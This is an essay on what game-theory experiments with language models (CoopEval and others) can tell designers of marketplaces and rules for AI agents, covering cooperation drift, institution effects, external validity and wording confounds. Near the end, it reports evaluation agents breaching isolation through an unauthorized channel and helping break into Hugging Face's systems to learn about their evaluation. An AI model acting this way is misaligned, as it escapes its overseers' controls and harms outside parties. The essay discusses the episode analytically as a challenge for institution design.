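# What Game Experiments with Language Models Can Tell the Designers of Institutions for AI Agents

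## Games between language models and what they fail to predict

In a game experiment with language models, the models choose actions in a game with stated payoffs, and a researcher records their choices. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in a text called a prompt and produces a text in reply. The games come from game theory and experimental economics, and people have played them in laboratories for decades. Researchers now run them with models because companies have begun to deploy models as agents that negotiate, buy and bid for their owners, and these agents meet others with different owners and goals.

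Most of these experiments measure how often a model cooperates. The rates differ greatly between models, and they rise or fall from one release to the next. But a researcher can also hold the models fixed and measure the effect of changing the rules of the game, which is closer to what the designer of a marketplace or a contract form for AI agents needs to know.

### One experiment, from prompt to record

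*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes its full prompts, so a reader can follow one of its trials from start to finish. The game is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated. The prompt tells the model that it is in a decision-making game with another player and should maximize its own total points. It then lists two actions, using the neutral labels A0 and A1 instead of "cooperate" and "defect", and gives the points for every combination. In each cell below, the model's points come first.

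| | Other player cooperates (A0) | Other player defects (A1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates (A0)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Model defects (A1)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players move at the same time. In this version, each player states a probability for each action, and the software uses those probabilities to draw the player's action.

In one trial the player was Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. It wrote p for its own probability of choosing A0 and q for the other player's, and worked out its expected points:

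2pq + (1 − p)(2q + 1) = 2q + 1 − p

The model controls only p, while the other player controls q. Every increase in p lowers the total, so the model put 0% on A0 and 100% on A1. The software logged a defection and a score of 1 point, which means the other player also defected. A cooperation rate is the share of cooperative choices across many such logs. The opponent can be a copy of the same model, a different model, a person, or a short script such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

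Defecting is a dominant action in this game, meaning that it earns more points whatever the other player does. It earns 3 points instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The only equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 2.

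A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, each of three players has one point and may put it into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally whether or not they contributed. A contributed point returns only half a point to its giver, so in equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone ends with 1 point, although full contribution would give everyone 1.5.

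The stag hunt poses a different problem. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 points each, and two who both go for a hare get 2 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The difficulty is being sure that the partner will hunt stag, since neither hunter is tempted to cheat a partner who does.

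In a repeated game, the same players meet for several rounds, and the prompt includes the history of play. Tewolde and colleagues add that another round will follow with a probability of 80%. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, although the payoffs within each round are unchanged. Suppose each player cooperates until somebody defects, then defects in every later round. Steady cooperation is worth 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points in expectation. Defecting now brings 3 points once and 1 point in every later round, or 3 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 7 points in expectation, so neither player gains by defecting first.

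Players lose this incentive to cooperate if they know which round is the last. A player can defect in the last round without being punished later, so a promise to cooperate in that round is worthless in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

### Disposition and institution

A model's disposition is how it tends to act in a game under fixed rules. The institution is the set of rules and infrastructure under which agents interact, including what each agent sees, which agents may make binding commitments, and who pays whom. Researchers study dispositions to predict what a later model will do, whereas they study institutions to learn how the outcome changes when the rules change but the agents and the underlying game stay the same. This difference in outcome is the institution effect.

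*CoopEval* provides evidence about both the dispositions of models and the effects of institutions. In the plain one-round games, which test dispositions, every recent model defected nearly always, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of them. Tewolde and colleagues also tested an institution by letting the same six models sign payment contracts with each other, and average payoffs moved about 80% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation.

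The distinction between rules and dispositions matters because the designer of a marketplace for agents controls only the rules. Participants decide which models to send, and developers replace those models every few months. If the models' dispositions were stable, the designer could measure them once and plan around them.

### How far cooperation rates move

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, for a total of 51,906 trials. Each prompt contained the rules, the number of rounds (usually ten), the full history of play and a request for the next move. The prompts labeled the actions with random pairs of letters, so that a model's preference for a letter could not be mistaken for cooperation.

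Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

These headline numbers need careful interpretation because Affonso ran two designs. Sixteen mostly cheap models played each other, themselves and scripts, with five trials for each pairing. Nine larger models played only scripts, with one trial each. The table separates the two designs for the three developers with several models.

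| Developer | Smaller models, against models and scripts | Larger models, against scripts only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

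The OpenAI decline is in the smallest models, and size explains part of it, since GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano are of the same generation but differ by 23 points. Within the Mini line alone, the decline is still steep, from 50.3% to 6.3%. The larger OpenAI models fell and then recovered, so extending their downward trend past GPT-5.3 would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-5.4. Extending Google's upward trend would likewise have given the wrong prediction for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's larger models barely changed, but the data for them cover only the step from version 4.5 to 4.6.

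Opponents also account for some of the spread in cooperation rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after a defection, so its average depends heavily on its opponents. Its opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which also played other models, had opponents who had cooperated in 50%. Differences in opponents do not fully explain the gap between the most and least cooperative models, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

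The study also calls for caution because it is a single-author preprint, and the trial counts it gives for its two designs add up to more than its stated total. The rates pool ten games, although one of the paper's figures labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the ten are variants of the prisoner's dilemma, the main one with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 instead of 2, 1, 3 and 0. Three are public goods games, and in another, the El Farol bar problem, players decide whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only when it is not crowded. I would trust any single percentage less than the finding that rates differ and drift, especially for the larger models, where each rate comes from 56 to 90 trials.

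Other abilities varied far less than cooperation. Affonso measures the spread between models with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination, in games such as the stag hunt, and 0.11 for strategic depth, in games that reward thinking several steps ahead. For cooperation it is about 0.5, calculated from the 25 published rates. In one of the depth games, each player picks a number between 0 and 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins, so the equilibrium guess is 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that frontier models in a separate experiment guessed around 18, while people guess around 37. Models from different developers are therefore more alike in how they reason about a game than in whether they cooperate.

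### The same model, a different answer

Even a single model's cooperation rate varies between experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took part in both large studies, almost always defected in the one-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, but in Affonso's ten-round games it cooperated in every first round and in 69.0% of rounds overall. The two studies differ in payoffs, opponents, wording and number of rounds, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Backward induction does not explain the gap, because it implies defection in both.

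A cooperation rate can also obscure why a model cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues found answers in which GPT-4o recognized the dominant action and then randomized anyway to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation in about half of its games may not reflect moderate goodwill.

Explanations of the drift have not held up well either. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, while Llama 3, its developer's successor to Llama 2, exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) pointed to reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation in a public goods game where traditional models did better. A year later, Tewolde and colleagues saw recent models defect both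 with and without reasoning. In Affonso's data, turning reasoning on changed Claude Haiku 4.5's result by half a point.

The best evidence for continuity between model generations comes from *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026). The models wrote complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of picking individual moves, with 25 strategies for each of three briefs (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). The strategies then competed in a simulated population of twelve agents, where higher scorers displaced lower scorers until one type remained. When the types started with equal shares, the aggressive type took over in 2% of runs with strategies by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the cooperative type in 49%. An earlier study had found 4% and 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

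The match is striking, but it is weak evidence about whether either model would choose to cooperate, since the prompt assigned the attitude. The simulation measures how well the strategies do against each other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, two cooperative strategies earned about 3 points a round when paired and two aggressive ones about 1, so selection by payoff favors cooperation. The stability may therefore come more from the repeated game than from the models. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes that a related study with hundreds of agents and another form of selection found worse collective outcomes with newer models.

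### Rule effects can vary as well

The effects of some institutions vary across models as much as the models' dispositions do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares play with a fixed partner and play with changing partners. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and in 28.5% with changing ones. The cooperation rate of Gemma, a Google model, fell only from 93% to 88%. Alibaba's Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Microsoft's Phi cooperated more with changing partners, at 50% compared with 28%.

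Something similar happens when researchers tell the players how alike they are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that the effect of this signal in the prisoner's dilemma "varies drastically from model to model". Some models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed, not what it was.

A designer who had tested changing partners on Phi alone would have concluded that this raises cooperation, and would have been badly wrong about people. Measuring an institution's effect once, on whatever models are available, is therefore not enough. The designer also needs a reason to expect the same effect with different agents. The natural place to look for one is in the payoffs, by checking whether the new rule changes what a player gains by cooperating or only changes the text that the model reads.

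## How an experiment can test a rule without predicting behavior

Choosing between two sets of rules requires less knowledge of the agents than predicting what they will do does. We can state this difference exactly with some notation.

### Levels and differences

Write Y(a, m) for the outcome when agents a play under institution m. The outcome may be a cooperation rate, an average payoff or the revenue from an auction. Let m0 stand for the existing rules and m1 for the same rules with one change, such as a fine for defecting. The institution effect is then

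D(a) = Y(a, m1) − Y(a, m0)

An experiment measures this effect for today's agents, but the designer cares about later agents, here called b. The designer would need the level, Y(b, m1), to forecast how often they will cooperate under the new rules, but needs only the sign of D(b) to choose between the two sets of rules, since m1 is better whenever D(b) is positive.

In an invented example, a model called Alder cooperates in 50% of games under the existing rules and in 80% under the new ones. Its developer then replaces it with either Birch or Cedar.

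| Invented model | Existing rules (m0) | New rules (m1) | Institution effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (old) | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Birch (new) | 5% | 60% | +55 points |
| Cedar (new) | 5% | 4% | −1 point |

If Birch arrives, a forecast based on Alder is 45 points too high under the existing rules and 20 points too high under the new ones. The forecast gets the size of the effect wrong but the sign right, so a designer who adopted the new rules after testing them on Alder made a good choice. If Cedar arrives, the forecast for the new rules is 76 points too high, and adopting them was a bad choice because they make the outcome slightly worse.

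Birch and Cedar behave identically under the existing rules, so a designer who measures their dispositions in the plain game still cannot tell which of them has arrived. The designer needs either a trial under the new rules or a reason to think the new rules will work on both.

The sign of D(b) is not always enough, either. If the new rules cost money to run, perhaps because somebody has to check every transaction, they are worth adopting only if D(b) is larger than that cost. A regulator who allows a market only while fraud stays below some limit needs to know the level of fraud.

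### Better agents or better rules

Since Y depends on both a and m, people can improve an outcome by changing the agents or the rules. Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, changes the agents. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that institutions need their own research field because aligning each model does not by itself secure a good collective outcome. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly argues for aligning the whole system of interacting agents, including their roles, incentives and accountability. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, warn that individually aligned agents can still produce unsafe results together when they draw on resources they already share, such as databases and computing power.

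In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that faithfully earn as many points as they can for their owners will both defect, which leaves both owners worse off than if the agents had cooperated. Changing the rule could help the owners, but making the agents more obedient would not.

Törnberg proposes to study rules by running populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources under different institutions. This amounts to measuring D(a). His main example is scientific publishing by AI agents. Agents in one population might have to earn credits by reviewing papers before they could submit any, while agents in a matched population reviewed voluntarily. He also recommends testing rules in combination, because an incentive that sustains cooperation under one arrangement may encourage collusion under another. Here, m stands for the whole bundle of rules.

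Törnberg does not assume that human institutions will work unchanged for agents, because many human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, and an operator can copy or replace an agent at will. He proposes a research program but so far reports no results from such comparisons, and he runs the experimental journal that he describes as an illustration.

Changing the agents can also change the outcome. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu want evaluators to use games to estimate a model's preferences, and developers to train models toward chosen preferences. They describe a simulated market in which two agents, prompted not to undermine profits, repeatedly set prices. Two copies of GPT-4o drifted to the monopoly price and sometimes above it. Copies trained to maximize their own gain settled at the monopoly price. Copies trained to give weight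 to a moral rule, roughly "act as you would want everyone to act", resisted stable collusion.

The rules of this market stayed the same, so the differences came from the agents. A company that sends out its own agents can use such training, but the designer of an open marketplace can't, because they control only the rules. Chen and colleagues would also require a new test whenever the model, its prompt or its tools change, which is consistent with the drift in cooperation rates between releases.

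### Three claims that an experiment can support

An experiment on rules may support the claim that an institution can work, that a theoretically sound institution can fail in use, or that one institution works better than another. These claims differ in how much evidence they need and in what must stay the same for them to apply to later agents.

One clear success is enough to establish that an institution can work. In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook answered critics who dismissed laboratory findings because the settings were artificial and the subjects unrepresentative. He argued that many experimenters do not intend to generalize to real life. They may be testing what a theory implies for the laboratory, or showing what can occur, "even if it rarely does". For example, if two language models sign a contract and keep it, they refute the claim that no language model can do so.

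A rule's success in an experiment carries over to later agents as long as they can still understand the rule and still gain by following it. Even then, the experiment does not show how often they will follow it.

A single case can also show that a sound institution, meaning one whose rule has an equilibrium with a good outcome on paper, can fail in use. It is harder to find out what failed. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, points out that every test of a theory also relies on the auxiliary hypotheses that the payoffs are adequate, the subjects relevant and the instructions clear. When the result contradicts the theory, the reason may be that one of these hypotheses is false.

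The assumption about payoffs is especially doubtful for language models. In a chapter on market experiments, Smith explains that an experimenter can give value to a worthless token by giving each buyer a table that lists how much real money the experimenter will pay for the first unit, the second and so on. A language model is instead told to maximize its points, and the researcher has to hope that this instruction affects its choices the way money affects a buyer's.

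Whether a failure recurs with later models depends on its cause. If a model failed because it could not do the arithmetic that a rule required, a later model may succeed. But if the rule relies on a penalty that nobody can collect, a more capable model will not make the penalty collectible.

To show that one institution beats another, an experimenter has to measure D(a). The result must also hold for agents nobody has tested, so D(b) must have the same sign as D(a). Designers want this claim most, and it needs the most support. Economists have argued for decades about when such a comparison holds outside the laboratory.

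### When a direction carries over

Vernon L. Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, took the optimistic view that what experimenters learn about people and institutions in the laboratory also applies outside it "where similar ceteris paribus conditions prevail", meaning where the other relevant conditions are alike. He called this principle parallelism. The principle depends on that condition, which is in one way easier to meet for language models than for people, because a researcher can test the same model that a company is using. It is also harder to meet, because the company may be using a different model a few months later.

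Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, make the condition more precise. They start from a framework by the economists Falk and Heckman, in which an outcome has many causes and the experimenter varies one while holding the rest fixed. Here the experimenter varies the institution and holds the other causes fixed, including the agents.

The size of an effect carries over only if the causes are separable, which with two sets of rules means that D(a) is the same for all agents. Cooperation rates cannot satisfy this in general, because a model that already cooperates 80% of the time cannot gain another 30 points. The direction carries over if no difference in the other causes reverses the effect. Alder and Birch meet this weaker condition, with gains of 30 and 55 points, but Cedar violates it.

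Kessler and Vesterlund illustrate the weaker condition with the winner's curse. When bidders are unsure what an item is worth, the one who overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much. In experiments with students, having more bidders raised the seller's revenue, while public information about the item's value lowered it. Oil company executives may be better than students at avoiding the curse, but a larger group of them still contains more people who fall for it, and public information still helps those who do. Both effects should therefore have the same direction among executives, even if their size differs.

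Economists reasoned this way when they tested designs for the US Federal Communications Commission's radio spectrum auctions. Charles Plott called such experiments testbeds. According to Kessler and Vesterlund, the experimenters expected the same general principles of bidding to operate in the experiments and the real sale, but did not expect the revenue figures to match. Alvin Roth named this approach in the title of a 2002 paper, *The Economist as Engineer*.

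Levitt and List (2007), the best-known sceptics, argue in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* that five influences besides money shape what people do in a laboratory: moral considerations, knowing that somebody is watching, the context of the decision, the selection of participants, and the stakes. People who know that an experimenter is recording them may behave more generously than they would elsewhere.

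This criticism weakens measurements of how much people cooperate more than measurements of how cooperation differs between two sets of rules. If being watched raises the cooperation rate by ten points under both sets, subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect. If being watched matters more under one set, the difference is still biased. Levitt and List also exempt some tests of general theory from their demand that results should generalize. In another paper, which Kessler and Vesterlund quote, Levitt and List grant that the direction of laboratory findings is likely to generalize even when their size does not. List (2026) now describes laboratory experiments and field experiments in real markets as complements, and warns that field experiments cannot fill the gap left as economists move away from the laboratory.

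The direction of an effect does sometimes reverse outside the laboratory. In an all-pay charity auction, every bidder pays their bid, even if they lose. This format raised more money than other ways of collecting donations in laboratory experiments, as theory predicted, but less in field studies. The theory assumed that everyone takes part, and all the laboratory subjects did, but many donors in the field chose not to.

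Another reversal involved Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. They earned less than sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory, but a field study found the opposite. Katok and Kwasnica later traced the difference to how fast the price fell. It had fallen by between 0.75% and 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory, but by about 5% a day in the field study. When they varied the speed in a laboratory, the Dutch auction earned less than sealed bids when the price fell quickly and more when it fell slowly.

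Kessler and Vesterlund blame these reversals on experiments that left out an important feature of the real situation, not on laboratory methods themselves. That defense is fair, but a designer who relied on the experiments would still have chosen the wrong auction. Researchers did not learn that participation and clock speed mattered until field results contradicted the experiments. Game experiments with language models can easily repeat the mistake about participation. For example, the prisoner's dilemma prompt described earlier lists two actions and gives no option to leave the game.

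### Traders who bid at random

Another way to test a rule is to use agents so simple that their skill can explain hardly any of the result. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder did this in 1993. According to Ladley's review of such models, they compared markets of human traders, who were graduate business students, with markets of "zero-intelligence" computer programs. Both groups traded in a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers can post offers at any time and a trade takes place as soon as one side's offer is acceptable to the other.

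The programs picked their offers at random and never learned from experience. Their only constraint was that they could not trade at a loss. According to *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, prices were much more volatile than in the human markets, but average prices came close to the competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand. The random traders were also nearly as efficient as the humans, meaning that they obtained nearly as large a share of the possible gains from trade.

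Part of this success comes from preventing the traders from trading at a loss. A buyer then never pays more than the good is worth to it, and a seller never accepts less than the good costs it. So whenever the two agree on a price, the good is worth at least as much to the buyer as it costs the seller, and the trade creates a gain or at worst breaks even, however foolishly they chose their offers.

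This is strong evidence that an institution can work, and the artificial traders make it stronger because nobody can attribute the result to their cleverness. Mook had argued more generally that an artificial sample or setting may strengthen a finding.

The result does not extend to prices, though. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average prices of random traders can lie far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Gode and Sunder's markets had made it look as if the auction's structure was enough to bring prices to equilibrium. The choice of outcome Y therefore matters as much as the choice of agents, and a designer who cares about prices, not only the total gains from trade, cannot rely on the auction alone.

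An exchange cannot enforce the constraint against losses. It can check whether a buyer has enough money, but it cannot see what a good is worth to that buyer, so it cannot stop the buyer from paying more than that. Even this experiment therefore assumes that traders are sensible enough not to trade at a loss.

### A smaller prediction about behavior

If random traders need a sensible habit before an auction works, then language models presumably need some as well. This raises a serious objection, because D(a), the difference a rule makes, depends on the agents, a. Anyone who claims that a rule will help with later agents is therefore predicting how those agents will behave under two sets of rules. Researchers who could not predict one cooperation rate have no obvious reason to be confident about the difference between two.

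The objection is correct that institutions have effects only through their agents. But some predictions need much less knowledge of those agents than others. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Suppose we add a rule that fines every defection 1.5 points. Defecting then earns half a point less than cooperating, again whatever the other player does, so cooperation becomes the dominant action.

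The designer can predict the effect of this fine without knowing how generous the agents are, how they were trained or what they expect from each other. The prediction holds if the agents understand the fine, believe that somebody will collect it, and prefer more points to fewer. Agents that care only about points will move from 0% cooperation to 100%, and agents that already cooperate have no reason to stop. The designer can therefore be right that the fine does not lower cooperation even if they are wrong about how much the agents cooperate under the existing rules.

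A test of a smaller fine can easily mislead. With a fine of half a point, defection still pays half a point more than cooperation. A model that chooses partly at random, but leans toward whatever pays more, may cooperate somewhat more often under the fine because defecting pays less than before, and an experiment would then record a positive effect. A later model that always picks the better-paying action would defect with or without the fine, so the effect would be zero. Designers can see this danger in advance from the payoffs, but not from the old model's cooperation rates.

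Some models do not meet even these modest requirements. When Chen and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's preferences from several games, they found its choices "strikingly insensitive to payoff structure". Even a large fine might hardly change such a model's behavior. In the one-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, recent models defected almost universally, which suggests that the assumption about payoffs has become safer, at least when the prompt tells a model to maximize its points. It would be less safe for an agent whose owner gave it a vaguer goal.

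Agents may also find a way around the rule. In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity evaluations in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. As Törnberg recounts, they found an unauthorized channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation.

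The rules required isolation, but the agents were playing under an institution with communication. This is a more serious problem for the argument than an unexpected cooperation rate, because Y(a, m) assumes that the designer chooses m, and capable agents can change part of m themselves. A fine on defection, for example, does little if an agent can hide its defections or return under a new name.

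The reply to the objection therefore works for rules that change payoffs enough to change an agent's best response, as long as the agents respond to payoffs and cannot escape the rule. It gives much less support to a rule that works through its wording, because the designer then has no argument from incentives for expecting a new model to react as the old one did. Such a rule may still be useful, but the designer would have to test it again with each new model.

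For either kind of rule, it helps to run the comparison with agents that differ as much as possible: random programs, scripts that always choose the best response, and models from several developers. If the effect has the same sign for all of them, it is less likely to reverse with the next model. It also helps to vary the conditions the agents face. In the Dutch auction, a wider range of bidders would not have revealed the effect of the clock's speed if all of them had faced a fast clock.

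## Telling the effect of incentives from the quirks of a model

A language model receives a new rule as text in its prompt. When a researcher adds a fine for defecting, both the payoffs and the wording change, and either change may increase cooperation. An effect is a quirk if it comes from the wording, training data or format rather than from the payoffs, and the model's next release may not show it.

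Wording can produce such an effect because a word like "agreement" or "penalty" may trigger the behavior that usually goes with it in the training data. A model may also recognize the game and repeat what textbooks recommend, making little use of the numbers in the prompt. Or it may react to the presence of an extra paragraph, whatever the paragraph contains.

It is hard to prevent a model from recognizing a game. Tewolde and colleagues used neutral action labels and left out the names of their games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* used the same kind of prompt, but Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, called the game a prisoner's dilemma in its reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash used a formula with the letters T, R and P, the textbook symbols for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs, though these symbols appear nowhere in the prompt. Recognizing the game is a problem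 if the model then answers as if the payoffs were the textbook's, but not if it applies the theory to the actual payoffs.

### Changing the payoffs and the words separately

The most direct test is to change the numbers in a prompt while keeping the wording the same. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* does this with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt states how similar the other player's decision-making is to each model's own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and the researchers collected ten answers at each level.

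The similarity score does not change the payoffs, so defecting remains the dominant action. A player may still reason that a similar partner will probably reach the same conclusion, so its own decision to cooperate is evidence that both will cooperate. Evidential decision theory accepts this reasoning, while causal decision theory rejects it because neither player's choice causes the other's.

For a player who accepts the argument, the payoffs determine how high the score must be to make cooperating the better choice. Suppose the partner follows the player's choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more once s exceeds 50%. The researchers also raised what each player receives when the other cooperates, so that mutual cooperation gave 5 points in one version and 10 in another. This lowers the threshold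 to 20% and 10%, respectively.

Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 changed their choices in line with this calculation. With the original payoffs, they reached full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%, but with the higher payoffs they were already close to full cooperation from scores of 10% to 30% onward. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten leaves the threshold at 50%, and doing so did not qualitatively change their choices. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score in every version, as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 fit neither theory, as its cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero at higher scores.

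The opposite test changes the words and keeps the payoffs. The researchers replaced "similar" with "different", so "70% similar" became "30% different". Gemini and GPT hardly reacted, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma now cooperated only when the prompt described the partner as 0% different, and Claude defected throughout. Gemma had responded sensibly to the payoffs, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

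A researcher can swap action labels or the story in the same way, for instance by turning the two players into shops that set prices. New words may describe a different situation, so a changed choice is not always a quirk. The first version of the similarity prompt told the model that it was X% similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean shared style or values, others a correlation between answers, and others a chance that both answers came from the same distribution. These readings can justify different choices, and the researchers rewrote the sentence until one reading predominated.

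### A two-by-two design

Testing every combination of payoffs and wording shows how much each contributes. For example, the previous section's fine of 1.5 points on defection makes cooperation the dominant action. To test its effect, a researcher writes four prompts. Two only list the points for each outcome, one with the fine already subtracted and one without a fine. The other two add a sentence that mentions a penalty for defecting and states its size, which is 1.5 points in one and zero in the other. The cooperation rates below are invented.

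| Invented model | No fine, plain words | No fine, penalty words | Fine, plain words | Fine, penalty words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Hazel | 10% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Rowan | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

An ordinary experiment would compare only the first and last columns, where the rate rises by 80 points for every model. The middle columns show how the models differ. The fine adds 70 points to Elm's rate with either wording, while the words add only 10. For Hazel, a sentence announcing a penalty of zero produces nearly all of the gain, and this effect would disappear in a model that took the zero into account.

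Rowan responds only when the fine and the sentence appear together. It may have overlooked the fine in the list of points. The designer can fix that by stating the fine clearly, though a more capable model may notice it anyway.

Such comparisons need many trials. If a model cooperates about half the time, a rate estimated from ten independent yes-or-no choices has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 22 points. Ten trials per cell would be enough to detect the contrast between Elm and Hazel, but not a wording effect of 10 points.

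### A rule with nothing in it

A placebo institution looks like a rule but gives players no reason to change what they do. If it raises cooperation as much as the real rule does, the real rule's incentives probably did not cause the increase.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* comes close to this test by varying the stated source of the similarity score. Some prompts attributed the score to a set of decision-theory problems, which bear directly on the game. Others attributed it to a personality test or a questionnaire on interests such as driving a bus. The placebo prompts attributed it to matches between two sequences of coin tosses or die rolls, and stated that the external process generating the sequences ignored anything the agents produced.

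Switching between meaningful sources made little difference, even though the prompt asked models to think hard about relevance. The models differed in how they treated random sources. At high scores, Gemini and Claude cooperated about as much as they did with real tests. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted the random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score reached 100%. GPT defected whatever the source. Simply describing a source in the prompt also removed Claude's strange peak, and its cooperation rose steadily with the score.

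The placebo was not perfectly empty, however, because after describing the coin tosses, the prompt still included the claim that the other agent's decision-making was, say, 90% similar. A model that cooperated may have relied on this claim rather than the description that undermined it. That would be a failure to check a claim, which is somewhat different from responding to noise. A cleaner placebo would include the match between the coin tosses but no claim about decision-making.

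Either explanation is bad for a marketplace. If agents cooperate because of a score they do not check, someone can invent a high score and exploit them, and a later model that does check may stop cooperating. The researchers caution that the behavior may not persist, and that publishing such manipulations can spoil future tests once models become familiar with them.

### Hiding the payoffs

A researcher can also leave out the payoff table and let agents learn from the points they earn, giving two groups identical initial prompts but different payoffs. If the groups' behavior then diverges in the direction their payoffs favor, the wording of the initial prompt cannot be the reason. This design also gives a model less to recognize, and it is closer to real markets, where participants rarely see a payoff table. But if the behavior doesn't diverge this way, the result is harder to interpret,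 because agents may respond well to incentives but be slow to learn what they are.

Hiding only the numbers does not separate the effect of incentives from a model's quirks. In one version of the similarity experiment, the prompt ranked the four outcomes for each player without giving points. The models behaved much as before, though they cooperated less around the point where they switched from defection to cooperation. Their reasoning shows that they had filled in points of their own, usually the standard ones of the prisoner's dilemma, so the similar behavior does not show that the result is robust.

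The ranking does not justify those numbers. It can be the same whether mutual cooperation is worth 2 points or 5, yet the threshold is 50% in the first case and 20% in the second. The researchers therefore call the agreement with their main result mostly coincidental. Agents in a real transaction could also substitute the textbook's stakes whenever a contract leaves the stakes unstated, and these may be far from the true ones.

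### When behavior moves the wrong way

Theory often predicts which way behavior should move when a parameter changes, and sometimes that it should not move at all. In the three-player public goods game, contributing a point leaves the giver half a point worse off, and each partner who also contributes gives half a point back. With two partners of similarity s, the expected return is s, so contributing raises the expected payoff when s is above 50%, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity. The researchers point out that when s is 50%, both partners follow only 25% of the time, but this does not affect the expected return because each partner's contribution adds to it separately. Whatever these two models did correctly with one partner in the prisoner's dilemma did not carry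 over to the game with two.

Repeated games offer a similar test. The earlier comparison of steady cooperation with defecting now assumed an 80% chance of another round. For any chance δ, the advantage of cooperating is

(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

points in the prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues. This advantage is 1.3 points when δ is 0.7, 3 points at 0.8 and 8 points at 0.9. The same calculation applies under a reputation rule, where players change partners every round but see their partners' past actions, provided that future partners punish a defector. A higher δ should therefore help cooperation, or at least not hurt it.

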